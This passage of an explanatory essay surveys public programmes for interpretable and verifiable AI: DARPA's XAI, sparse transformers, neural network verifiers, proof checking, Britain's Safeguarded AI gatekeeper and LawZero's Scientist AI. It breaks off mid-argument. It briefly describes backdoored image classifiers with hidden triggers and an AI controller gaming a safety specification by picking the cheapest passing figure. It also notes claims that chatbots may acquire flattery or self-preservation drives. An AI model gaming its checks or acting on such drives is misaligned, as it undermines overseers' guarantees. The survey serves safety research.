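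The evidence is weakest on whether users would pay for provably correct software. DARPA funded both the research and its first serious application, and by 2017 no government had made a kernel like seL4 a general requirement for the systems it bought. RATP's order for the Paris metro is a better example of a paying user, because RATP needed safe software for its own line.

HACMS also showed that engineers can prove something useful about a system without understanding most of it. The kernel would have confined a neural network just as it confined the camera's Linux software, and could have kept the network away from the controls. But if the network had been choosing the route, the proof would not have made the route any safer.

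## Interpretable and verifiable AI designs: what they can do and what they cost, 2017–2026

If a neural network did choose the helicopter's route, engineers would have to understand the network or check every route it proposed. In May 2017, DARPA began a four-year programme, Explainable AI (XAI), to help people understand such networks.

### What DARPA learned about explanations

In DARPA's explainable AI programme, eleven teams built systems that could explain their decisions, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. Gunning and Aha describe the goal in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* as AI whose decisions end users could understand and "appropriately" trust. For example, an intelligence analyst should be able to see why the software flagged some activity.

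Some teams trained neural networks to produce an explanation along with each answer, and others chose models with a more readable structure. A few left the original model unchanged, varied its inputs and fitted a simpler, readable model to the outputs. The simpler model only approximates the original, so its explanation can be wrong in any particular case.

DARPA expected explainable systems to be less accurate, because the most accurate methods of the time were also the hardest to explain. But *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's last manager, reports a technique that raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on pictures of birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on pictures of aircraft. The technique compares the evidence behind a decision with the evidence the network saw in training.

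About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. They preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their work only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. The effort of reading an explanation could also make people perform worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. In one study, people played a version of the video game StarCraft 2 with an AI helper. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, the team's 2021 account, reports that explanations improved the players' understanding of the helper and their results, and that the team found no significant improvement without them.

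In another study, radiologists who saw example images chosen to explain an algorithm's decisions predicted the algorithm's answer more accurately than they identified the patient's condition. That is a success if the aim is to understand the system, but a doctor who can predict the algorithm's answer still doesn't know whether it is right.

DARPA had planned to test the teams on the same problems, as it had done for speech recognition, but decided that a variety of problems would be more valuable. Its evaluators instead graded the design of each team's study. The programme therefore produced good evidence that explanations can help people, but much weaker evidence about which kind helps most.

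### Networks with most connections removed

In an ordinary language model, almost every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Training tends to spread each concept over many neurons and involve each neuron in many concepts, which makes the network very hard to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group at OpenAI removed most of these connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

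The group trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task it removed parts of the model until it had the smallest circuit that still performed well. The circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. One of them decides whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark:

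1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark.
2. Another takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, an attention head, which copies information from earlier positions, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value.
4. A positive value makes the model print a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

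The whole circuit has nine connections. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze every neuron outside the circuit at its average value, but it mostly couldn't when they disabled only the circuit. This is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a user's feeling that it makes sense.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list dilutes this average. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols give 0.2, but among 100 symbols they give only 0.02. The researchers predicted from the circuit that the model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

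Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of equal ability, both to train and to run. At that ratio, a model that would normally cost $1 million to train would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. They expect better engineering to bring some savings, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also spent about a day of a researcher's time on each circuit they interpreted by hand.

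Later work tried to automate the interpretation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A commercial language model then wrote a short rule for when that weight matters, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. On their strictest measure, they could explain 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no simple description.

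### Inspecting the models people already use

A funder could instead pay researchers to study ordinary models after they have been trained. Researchers usually train a second network to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then trace how one feature affects another.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Texas that led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento, which shows that the features influenced the answer rather than merely accompanying it. But the group got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. In more recent work cited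 by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, Orgad and colleagues traced ordinary models' ability to generate harmful text to a compact set of weights that researchers can remove.

Gao and colleagues object that such methods simplify computations that researchers only partly understand, so the circuits may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features. The tracing also leaves some of the model's attention unexplained and gives clean results for only one prompt at a time. Another method produced circuits with hundreds of thousands of connections, too many for a person to follow.

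Supporters of inspection can fairly reply that it works on the models people use without making them less capable. The OpenAI group accepts much of this argument. It has begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between the two at each layer, so that researchers can study an ordinary model through its sparse counterpart. In early tests, changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model also changed the ordinary model's answer.

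Whether inspection is enough depends on what the funder needs. A partial view of a model can help someone find a fault, but showing that the model has no dangerous behaviour also requires accounting for the parts that nobody has explained. Funders can measure how well inspection finds faults by planting some. DARPA's XAI programme worked with an American intelligence research agency on image classifiers that had been tampered with so that a hidden trigger in the picture caused a wrong answer. Turek reports that a person using a tool from Carnegie Mellon University did better than the automated systems of September 2020 did alone. This kind of contest rewards finding a real fault over giving a plausible explanation, but it cannot show that a model contains no other faults.

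### Adding handwritten digits with DeepProbLog

Some researchers use a neural network only for perception and leave the reasoning to logic. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) do this in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* by extending a relative of Prolog. In their main example, a program must find the sum of two handwritten digits. A neural network estimates which digit each picture shows, and a written rule adds the digits.

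Suppose the question is whether the sum is 1. The network gives these probabilities, with the remainder spread over other digits:

| | Shows 0 | Shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First picture | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Second picture | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The logical rules give two ways to get a sum of 1. Either the first picture shows 0 and the second shows 1, with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, or the first shows 1 and the second shows 0, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The two cases can't both be true, so the probability that the sum is 1 is 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50.

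The network can learn to read digits this way without labels for the individual pictures. If the correct sum is 1, adding 0.01 to the probability that the first picture shows 0 raises the probability of the correct answer by 0.006. The same increase for 1 adds only 0.002. Training therefore pushes the network more strongly towards reading the first picture as 0.

In this test, adding logic improved accuracy:

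| Training pairs | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.46% | 97.20% |
| 3,000 | 78.32% | 92.18% |
| 300 | 23.64% | 67.19% |

The ordinary network had to learn addition from examples, while DeepProbLog was given the rule. Trained only on single digits, DeepProbLog also added two-digit numbers with 93.36 per cent accuracy.

The drawback is the extra computing time. For single-digit addition, preparing the logic took 0.01 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for evaluating the network and the resulting formula. For a simplified poker game, the preparation took 1.3 seconds and the evaluation 0.05. The program can save and reuse this preparation, but larger sets of rules can have far too many possible proofs. Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues (2025), in *DeepProofLog*, point out that computing the exact probability belongs to a class of problems that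 no known method always solves quickly. Their system uses a neural network to choose promising steps in a proof. They report that it outperforms earlier systems of this kind, but when there are too many possible steps to cover, it has to learn from a sample of proofs.

The logic can guarantee only that the addition is correct. If the network misreads a 3 as an 8, the program will add correctly but give the wrong sum, just as the British citizenship program would reach a wrong conclusion if someone entered the wrong father. Training through logic can also teach the network to satisfy the rule without reading the digits correctly. When Manhaeve and colleagues gave the system three pictures, the third showing the sum of the other two, the network learned to read every digit as 0, which satisfied the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. They had to change the training to penalise giving the same answer every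 time.

Digits suit this method because people already know the rules of addition. DARPA hopes to extend such combinations much further with its new CLARA programme, and Grosof uses DeepProbLog as an example.

### Proving bounds on a network

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given range. Take a tiny network whose input x lies between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Another outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the verifier has to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5:

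1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the total lies between 0 and 2. This is true but doesn't prove the property.
2. The verifier therefore splits the inputs into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the total is at most 1.
3. If x is at most 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the total is again at most 1.
4. The total never exceeds 1, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

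Each such split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons of this kind could require checking up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good verifiers calculate tighter bounds first so that they rarely have to split.

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. In 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The problems covered a wide range of networks and properties:

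| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter for chatbots | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence's rewordings gets the same classification |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice obeys set rules over whole ranges of flight conditions |
| Vision transformers, which use a design common in language models | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
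| Power-grid planner | 4,000–680,000 | Any breach of the grid's physical limits stays within a tolerance |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 input values change slightly |

The winner's high success rate applies to problems that researchers chose to be challenging but not hopeless. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as VGGNet16. The transformers in the competition were even smaller than VGGNet16, and their designers had deliberately made them shallow and narrow.

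Networks also lose accuracy when researchers train them to be easier to verify. In one set of problems, networks trained this way sorted small photographs into ten classes. The best network for changes of up to 2/255 labelled 83.54 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with well over 90 per cent for ordinary networks. The verifier could prove that the correct label was stable under those changes for only 66.04 per cent. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.19 and 35.49 per cent. Widening the 2/255 network raised its accuracy to 85.37 per cent but reduced the proven share to 60.28 per cent, because the verifier ran out of time more than twice as often.

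Verifiers can also contain bugs. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and an unfinished tool gave 955. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof whenever a tool reports that no counterexample exists, so that a separate program can check the result. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, which suggests that AI is making verification tools much faster to write.

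But the test checks only whether the label stays the same, so a network that wrongly classifies a tumour as harmless would still pass if it did so for every slight variation of the scan.

### Leaving the model opaque and checking its answers

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to check that answer, whatever method produced it. Similarly, a small checker such as HOL or Isabelle can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language it can read, even if an opaque neural network wrote the proof.

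This approach advanced quickly in 2026. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, all written by one unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to the Xena Project (2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, about 45 per cent of the papers, or roughly 325, have computer-checkable proofs. Lean is a widely used proof checker.

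The model loses no ability under this arrangement, because nobody has to make it smaller, sparser or simpler. However, someone has to do the extra work of writing a formal proof, and any answer without one is discarded. A buyer who accepted only checked results would have had to set aside more than half of OpenAI's papers, including some that were surely correct. But unchecked papers can contain errors. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported that the cause was a sign error, which a proof checker would reject.

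A proof checker does not check whether a theorem answers the question people wanted answered. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no such force (Terence Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*, 2026). A checker can confirm both proofs, but someone has to read the two theorems to know which question each one answers.

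Checking outputs has advanced fastest of these approaches, largely because the checker can stay small while the model that searches for answers grows. Better models find more proofs, whereas verifying or interpreting a larger network directly means considering more cases or reading more circuits. Output checking is also what a government could most readily buy for its strongest models today, provided that someone can say precisely what a correct answer is. People can do this for a theorem, a compiler or the part of a chip that adds numbers, but nobody has done it for good medical advice or a fair hiring decision.

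The helicopter's route is an intermediate case. A small program could check that each proposed route stays at least 50 metres from every building on a map, even if an opaque network had planned it. Before the program could check that the route endangers nobody, someone would have to turn that aim into conditions about people, weather and unmapped buildings. Writing such specifications is slow, skilled work, so Britain's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build tools for it.

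## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and its change of course, 2024–2026

ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million in 2024. The programme's first director, the software engineer David Dalrymple, set out to show that powerful AI could run important physical systems under a mathematical guarantee of safety, a larger aim than making specifications easier to write. He hoped that if this worked, governments and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only in this way.

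*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, argued that the usual tests could never supply such a guarantee. Evaluators put a finite set of questions to a model, and hired attackers try as many tricks as they have time for. These tests can reveal a danger but can't rule one out, because a user may still cause harm with a prompt that nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a bound on the chance of harm that would hold across an infinite range of starting conditions, which only a proof can provide.

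### A grid, half an hour at a time

The method comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper by Dalrymple and 16 others, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The method has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier must prove that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification. Dalrymple called the arrangement a "gatekeeper" because it blocks any action that lacks a proof.

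One of ARIA's examples was balancing an electricity grid. Take a small grid with wind turbines, gas plants and a battery, where an AI decides every half hour how much power the gas plants should supply. With made-up numbers, the world model might state:

- Demand will be between 950 and 1,050 megawatts, with at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of falling outside that range.
- Wind will supply between 180 and 260 megawatts, with the same small chance of falling outside.
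- The battery can add up to 60 megawatts for the whole half hour.

The specification is that the chance of a shortage must be at most 1 in 10,000. The AI proposes 820 megawatts of gas, and the proof runs as follows:

1. If demand and wind stay within their ranges, the worst case is a demand of 1,050 and wind of 180, which leaves 870 megawatts to find.
2. Gas and battery together can supply 820 + 60 = 880 megawatts, so there is no shortage.
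3. A shortage can therefore happen only if demand or wind leaves its range. The chance of that is at most 1/20,000 + 1/20,000, or 1 in 10,000.
4. The proposal meets the specification, so the gatekeeper lets it through.

If the AI had proposed running the gas plants at a cheaper 800 megawatts, the plants and battery together could have supplied only 860, and the proof would have failed at step 2. Dalrymple planned a backup controller for such cases, with stronger guarantees but worse performance. In this example, it might run the gas plants at 880 megawatts, which covers the worst case without the battery.

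One option Dalrymple listed is to check each proposal, regardless of how the AI produced it. Another is to prove in advance that a neural network will always make acceptable proposals, which is much harder for the reasons seen in the verification contests.

Not every version of the plan required a strict proof. Dalrymple's revised thesis broadened the programme to include estimates that are guaranteed to become correct only as the computer does more and more work, provided that researchers also searched for the worst cases. Such an estimate may be useful, but a buyer should not confuse it with the four steps above.

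### When the model is wrong

The guarantee in this example covers one danger, a power shortage, for half an hour. The specification leaves out surpluses, which can also damage a grid. If demand is 950 megawatts and wind supplies 260, then 820 megawatts of gas is 130 too many. The model also assumes that the gas plants keep running. If a plant that supplies 200 megawatts breaks down, there may be a blackout even though the proof is correct.

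This is the main objection to the approach, and the Imperial College group had run into it in the 1980s with its rule on abandoned babies. A powerful AI makes the problem worse. An AI rewarded for low cost will learn to propose 810 megawatts, the lowest figure that passes, leaving no safety margin beyond what the model explicitly requires. If the model's assumptions about the wind are slightly too optimistic, the AI will tend to choose exactly the figures for which that error matters.

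Andrew Dickson argued more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he added, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough for a prover to derive strong guarantees about AI in the real world.

Supporters have several replies. One is that the model can allow for what its builders don't know. Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that could state a range of possibilities without giving probabilities, so that the proof would have to hold for the worst of them. The grid's engineers could then include the loss of any one plant of up to 200 megawatts, but they would have to run, or hold ready, 1,010 megawatts of gas instead of 810, about a quarter more.

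Another reply is to keep checking the model while the system runs. If incoming measurements stop matching the model's assumptions, the system can raise an alarm or switch to the backup controller. This works for a wind forecast that drifts slowly out of range, but it doesn't help if the first sign of the error is an accident.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also offers a way to limit how fast small modelling errors add up. If the chance that the world departs from the model is at most ε in each step, the guarantee survives n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. In the grid example, ε is 1 in 10,000, so the guarantee is at least 99.5 per cent likely to last through a day's 48 half hours. The same ε may not be strict enough for longer periods, because this minimum falls to 17 per cent over a year's 17,520 half hours.

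Someone also has to know ε. A grid operator who finds no departures in 30,000 half hours of records, or about 20 months, can be roughly 95 per cent confident that the true chance is below 1 in 10,000, if the half hours are independent. Showing in the same way that the chance is below one in a billion would take about 170,000 years of records. For rare disasters, ε therefore has to come from the model itself, whose accuracy is in doubt.

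Dalrymple's choice of applications shows that he took the difficulty seriously. He looked for systems that scientists already understand, that are not too sensitive to small disturbances, and that have many parts. Power grids, supply chains and clinical trials fit reasonably well. The replies are convincing for these systems, because engineers have records to test a model against and a safe fallback. They are much less convincing for an AI that talks to millions of people or designs new organisms, which are among the uses that make people worry about powerful AI.

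### Three sceptics to answer

Dalrymple organised the programme around claims that he expected sceptics to make:

| Original area | The sceptics' claim | What ARIA planned to demonstrate | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify what is safe in the real world | Software with which experts can build models, write specifications and check proofs | Work continues, with wider aims and more money |
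| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification could not compete | A trained controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation | ARIA cancelled it |
| Applications | Nobody would use such AI | An organisation that keeps a safeguarded system in daily use | ARIA redirected it to cybersecurity |

The programme began with theory projects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 of them, many in branches of mathematics that describe how to build large systems from smaller ones. Together they were to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the agency then offered £14.2 million for teams to turn the theory into a working platform and design its user interface, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers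 awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported that nine teams had begun work on applications.

These projects rested on a theory about international politics. Dalrymple reasoned that if safeguarded AI takes decades to develop and earns little in the meantime, every country will prefer to race ahead with ordinary AI whatever the others do. If it arrives soon and pays well, each country gains by waiting for it as long as the others wait too. He put the threshold at under 15 years and more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI. He thought people at the time expected about 30 years and 3 per cent, and that a successful programme could change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent. He presented these figures as assumptions in a simple model, but they show that the programme was meant to influence which kind of AI the world would build. None of the four programmes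 of the 1980s had attempted this for the sake of safety.

### "What if we just stop it right now?"

One non-profit organisation was to receive all £18 million for the machine learning area, nearly a third of the budget. It would adapt leading AI models for four tasks: helping experts write world models, reasoning consistently about them, proving that plans were safe, and training controllers that a verifier could approve. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes a first phase in which up to five teams had three and a half months to write full proposals. The call for the main award appeared in June 2025, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

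By the autumn Dalrymple expected to reject all the applicants. In an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, he said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would "come online soon by default". He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked why they didn't stop. Dalrymple had not realised he could do that so close to the deadline. The chief executive agreed in a single call, and the money went to the tools.

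A few months later, ARIA also cut back the work on applications, dropping a planned second round for physical systems such as grids but letting existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page attributes this to companies having released AI with dangerous uses. The gatekeeper was meant to be a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service, and the plan assumed that companies might hold such AI back.

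By May 2026 Dalrymple had become an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, had taken over as director. In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that countries had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient to AI that nobody had safeguarded.

### Did the abilities arrive?

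Dalrymple's forecast has held up well for software. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues gave ordinary language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose checker fills in much of the proof automatically, and on 27 per cent in Lean, which usually leaves more of the proof to the author. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Because these proofs concern compiled code, they do not depend on the compiler being correct.

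Private money has followed. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists several companies that now build such tools. One of them, Harmonic, used its AI to repair a library for arithmetic on very large numbers and to prove that a faster version gives the same results. Another, &Truth, has raised $70 million, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*. That is not far short of the whole British programme's budget. &Truth's co-founder Clark Barrett co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

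All of this evidence concerns writing proofs, mostly about programs, so it is little evidence about the other work the £18 million was meant to fund. Companies that sell AI for programming have a strong reason to make it good at proving code correct. They have less reason to train a grid controller that a verifier can approve, or to build a weather model with reliable error bounds. Nobody yet knows whether AI will also gain those abilities without public money.

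### Tools for agents, and firewalls

The new plan assumes that AI agents will write most proofs. Existing proof software stores work in text files and suits one person working at a time. Ammann wants a system closer to a database, one that would accept a new fact only if it came with a proof. Thousands of agents could search for proofs in parallel on their own copies and merge the results. No agent could add a false theorem unless the checker or its axioms were faulty. She compares the ambition with the relational model of 1970, the theory still behind most business databases.

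The tools should also handle systems too complicated for an ordinary proof. Suppose a controller halves the error in a grid's frequency every second. The square of the error then falls to a quarter of its value each second, and since it always falls, the error can never grow. Engineers call such an always-falling quantity a Lyapunov function. One is easy to find in this example, but for a neural network that controls a whole grid, an AI would have to search for one, possibly by training a second network. A small program would then check that the quantity always falls. This could extend the guarantee from the next half hour to the indefinite future, within the limits of the model.

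People still have to read the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme's money pays for ways to show them the unusual cases and hidden assumptions in a specification before they approve it. Another part pays social scientists to study how the people affected should decide what level of risk is acceptable.

For the applications, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals in cybersecurity, offered £20 million. Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Each team works in cycles of eight weeks:

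1. For six weeks it builds a component and proves its main security properties.
2. For one week a separate team of attackers, which has been able to watch the work throughout, tries to break the component.
3. In the last week the builders study the attackers' report and choose a new target, which can be more ambitious if AI has improved.

This is a sensible way to plan when nobody knows what AI will be able to prove next year. It also schedules the adversarial test early, as DARPA did with its helicopter, unlike the sellers of VIPER. A week is short for attacking several systems, though the attackers' access to the work partly makes up for that.

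Cybersecurity also suits the method better than electricity does. ARIA argues that an attack over a network can only send bits to a program, so engineers can in principle describe everything the program might do in response, without having to model the weather as they would for electricity. But this argument doesn't cover stolen passwords, tricked employees, faulty settings or compromised suppliers. By the estimate ARIA uses, purely technical attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the damage. ARIA also concedes that a specification may be incomplete and omit a real line of attack, which is why it hired the attackers.

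### What the money has produced

ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects and raised the funding to £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call set a start date of 1 September 2026, so a team that began on time would not have finished its first cycle until late October. By August, 7 of the 22 theory projects had closed and the rest were still running.

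The best-documented result from the original applications is in medicine supply. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in the field, built a library of mathematical models of their processes and picked out the most promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners. Britain's Alvey Programme mostly neglected this kind of useful groundwork. But the work is still some way from the original goal of an AI that runs a valuable physical system better than existing methods and carries a safety guarantee. With the second round gone and the programme due to end in late 2027, it is hard to see how ARIA could still reach that goal.

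### Good management and a smaller ambition

ARIA's handling of the change compares well with how the 1980s programmes were managed. ICOT kept building special machines after ordinary workstations had caught up with them. ARIA stopped its largest single award before anyone had received it, on the advice of the person who had designed it. The applicants lost months of work, and a few people made the decision quickly, based on a forecast that could have been wrong but so far looks right where it can be tested.

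But the same reasoning could apply to what ARIA funds now. It is supposed to support only work that is unlikely to happen without it. If AI companies and investors are already paying for proofs about software, ARIA needs to explain what a public programme adds by starting with them too. Free, open tools are part of the answer, since companies may keep theirs private. The case for public funding is stronger for the theory of physical and uncertain systems, where commercial interest is weaker, but ARIA has cancelled the round of applications that would have used that theory.

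Whether the programme also retreated depends on its original aim. ARIA always planned to adapt leading commercial models, not to replace the dominant paradigm. An early supporter overstated this plan in *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, calling it the most credible alternative to "scaled transformers", the kind of network behind today's language models.

Safeguarded AI did try to change how people would use that paradigm, by training controllers for verifiability, putting a gatekeeper in front of them and persuading governments to require one. Its attempt to steer the design of AI ended in November 2025. ARIA has stopped funding the controllers, and its director no longer counts on governments agreeing to require a gatekeeper. The remaining work will help people check the output of whatever AI the companies build, which may prove very valuable in software.

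## State bets on new kinds of AI in 2026

In 2026, ARIA stopped trying to change how AI companies design their models, while other public funders began to pay for new designs. Canada and Germany backed a laboratory that wants to build an AI with no goals of its own, and DARPA started a programme for AI that proves its answers. Germany and Britain also funded new kinds of AI for a different reason, to depend less on the leading AI companies.

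### Canada, Germany and LawZero

Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit laboratory LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. He was one of the researchers in Canada's small neural-network programme of the 2000s and co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. LawZero started with US$30 million from donors and had raised more than US$35 million by that August, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025).

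On 16 September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero several times as much. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) describes the C$300 million as secured, but LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of "up to" that amount. LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

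The two governments announced a joint total. The only evidence of Canada's share is weak. *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, an unsigned news summary from The Gentle Light, cites an unnamed source who put the sum under discussion with Ottawa at more than $100 million.

Both governments had a motive besides safety. In February 2026 they formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". A minister with that aim could count a new Canadian computing centre as a success even if LawZero's safety idea failed, which would make the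 funding harder to stop on scientific grounds.

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Companies train chatbots to please their users. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this teaches a model to "care" about the effects of its answers, which leads to flattery and can produce unintended goals. Learning to imitate human writing may add human drives, such as self-preservation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the result implicit agency.

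Their alternative, Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. The laboratory wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

The training data must separate facts from claims. Measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts, and almost everything else is recorded as something somebody said. For example, Bengio and colleagues would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The record is true even though the claim is false, and the Predictor must separately estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

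Suppose a company announces that its new drug works. Of 1,000 such drugs, 100 work and 900 don't. Companies always announce a drug that works, but they also announce half of those that don't:

1. The working drugs produce 100 announcements.
2. The others produce 450.
3. The chance that an announced drug works is therefore 100 ÷ 550, or about 18 per cent.

A language model trained on press releases learns to write that the drug works, whereas the Predictor should give an 18 per cent probability that it does. This figure is a posterior probability, which combines earlier knowledge with new evidence. The Predictor is trained to give the posterior probability for every question it might receive, given all of its data.

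The other requirement is consequence invariance, which means that training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. For example, if the Predictor forecasts that a bank will probably fail, frightened customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. Developers who kept whichever version had the best record after release might end up selecting for alarming, self-fulfilling forecasts. LawZero therefore trains and selects the Predictor only on a fixed set of data collected beforehand. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training does not reward it for causing them.

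For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system can show the statements to the user along with the answer. Users can then inspect the statements, but each estimate still comes from a neural network whose workings they can't follow.

Any action needs separate code, which developers can audit, and a guardrail that uses the Predictor to estimate harm. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on how to assure AI systems, gives the example of a program that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the Predictor puts the chance of a serious failure at 1 per cent without the patch and 5 per cent with it. The patch then raises the odds of failure from 1:99 to 1:19, a factor of about 5.2. If the guardrail allows at most a threefold increase, it blocks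 the patch.

LawZero's most immediate use for Scientist AI is to monitor other companies' models in this way. It would be a gatekeeper like the one in Britain's original Safeguarded AI plan, but it would rely on an estimate of harm instead of the proof the British plan called for.

### What the safety case proves

In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues published a formal argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if its use, even behind the guardrail, would make some specified harm more likely than a set limit allows. The argument has four steps:

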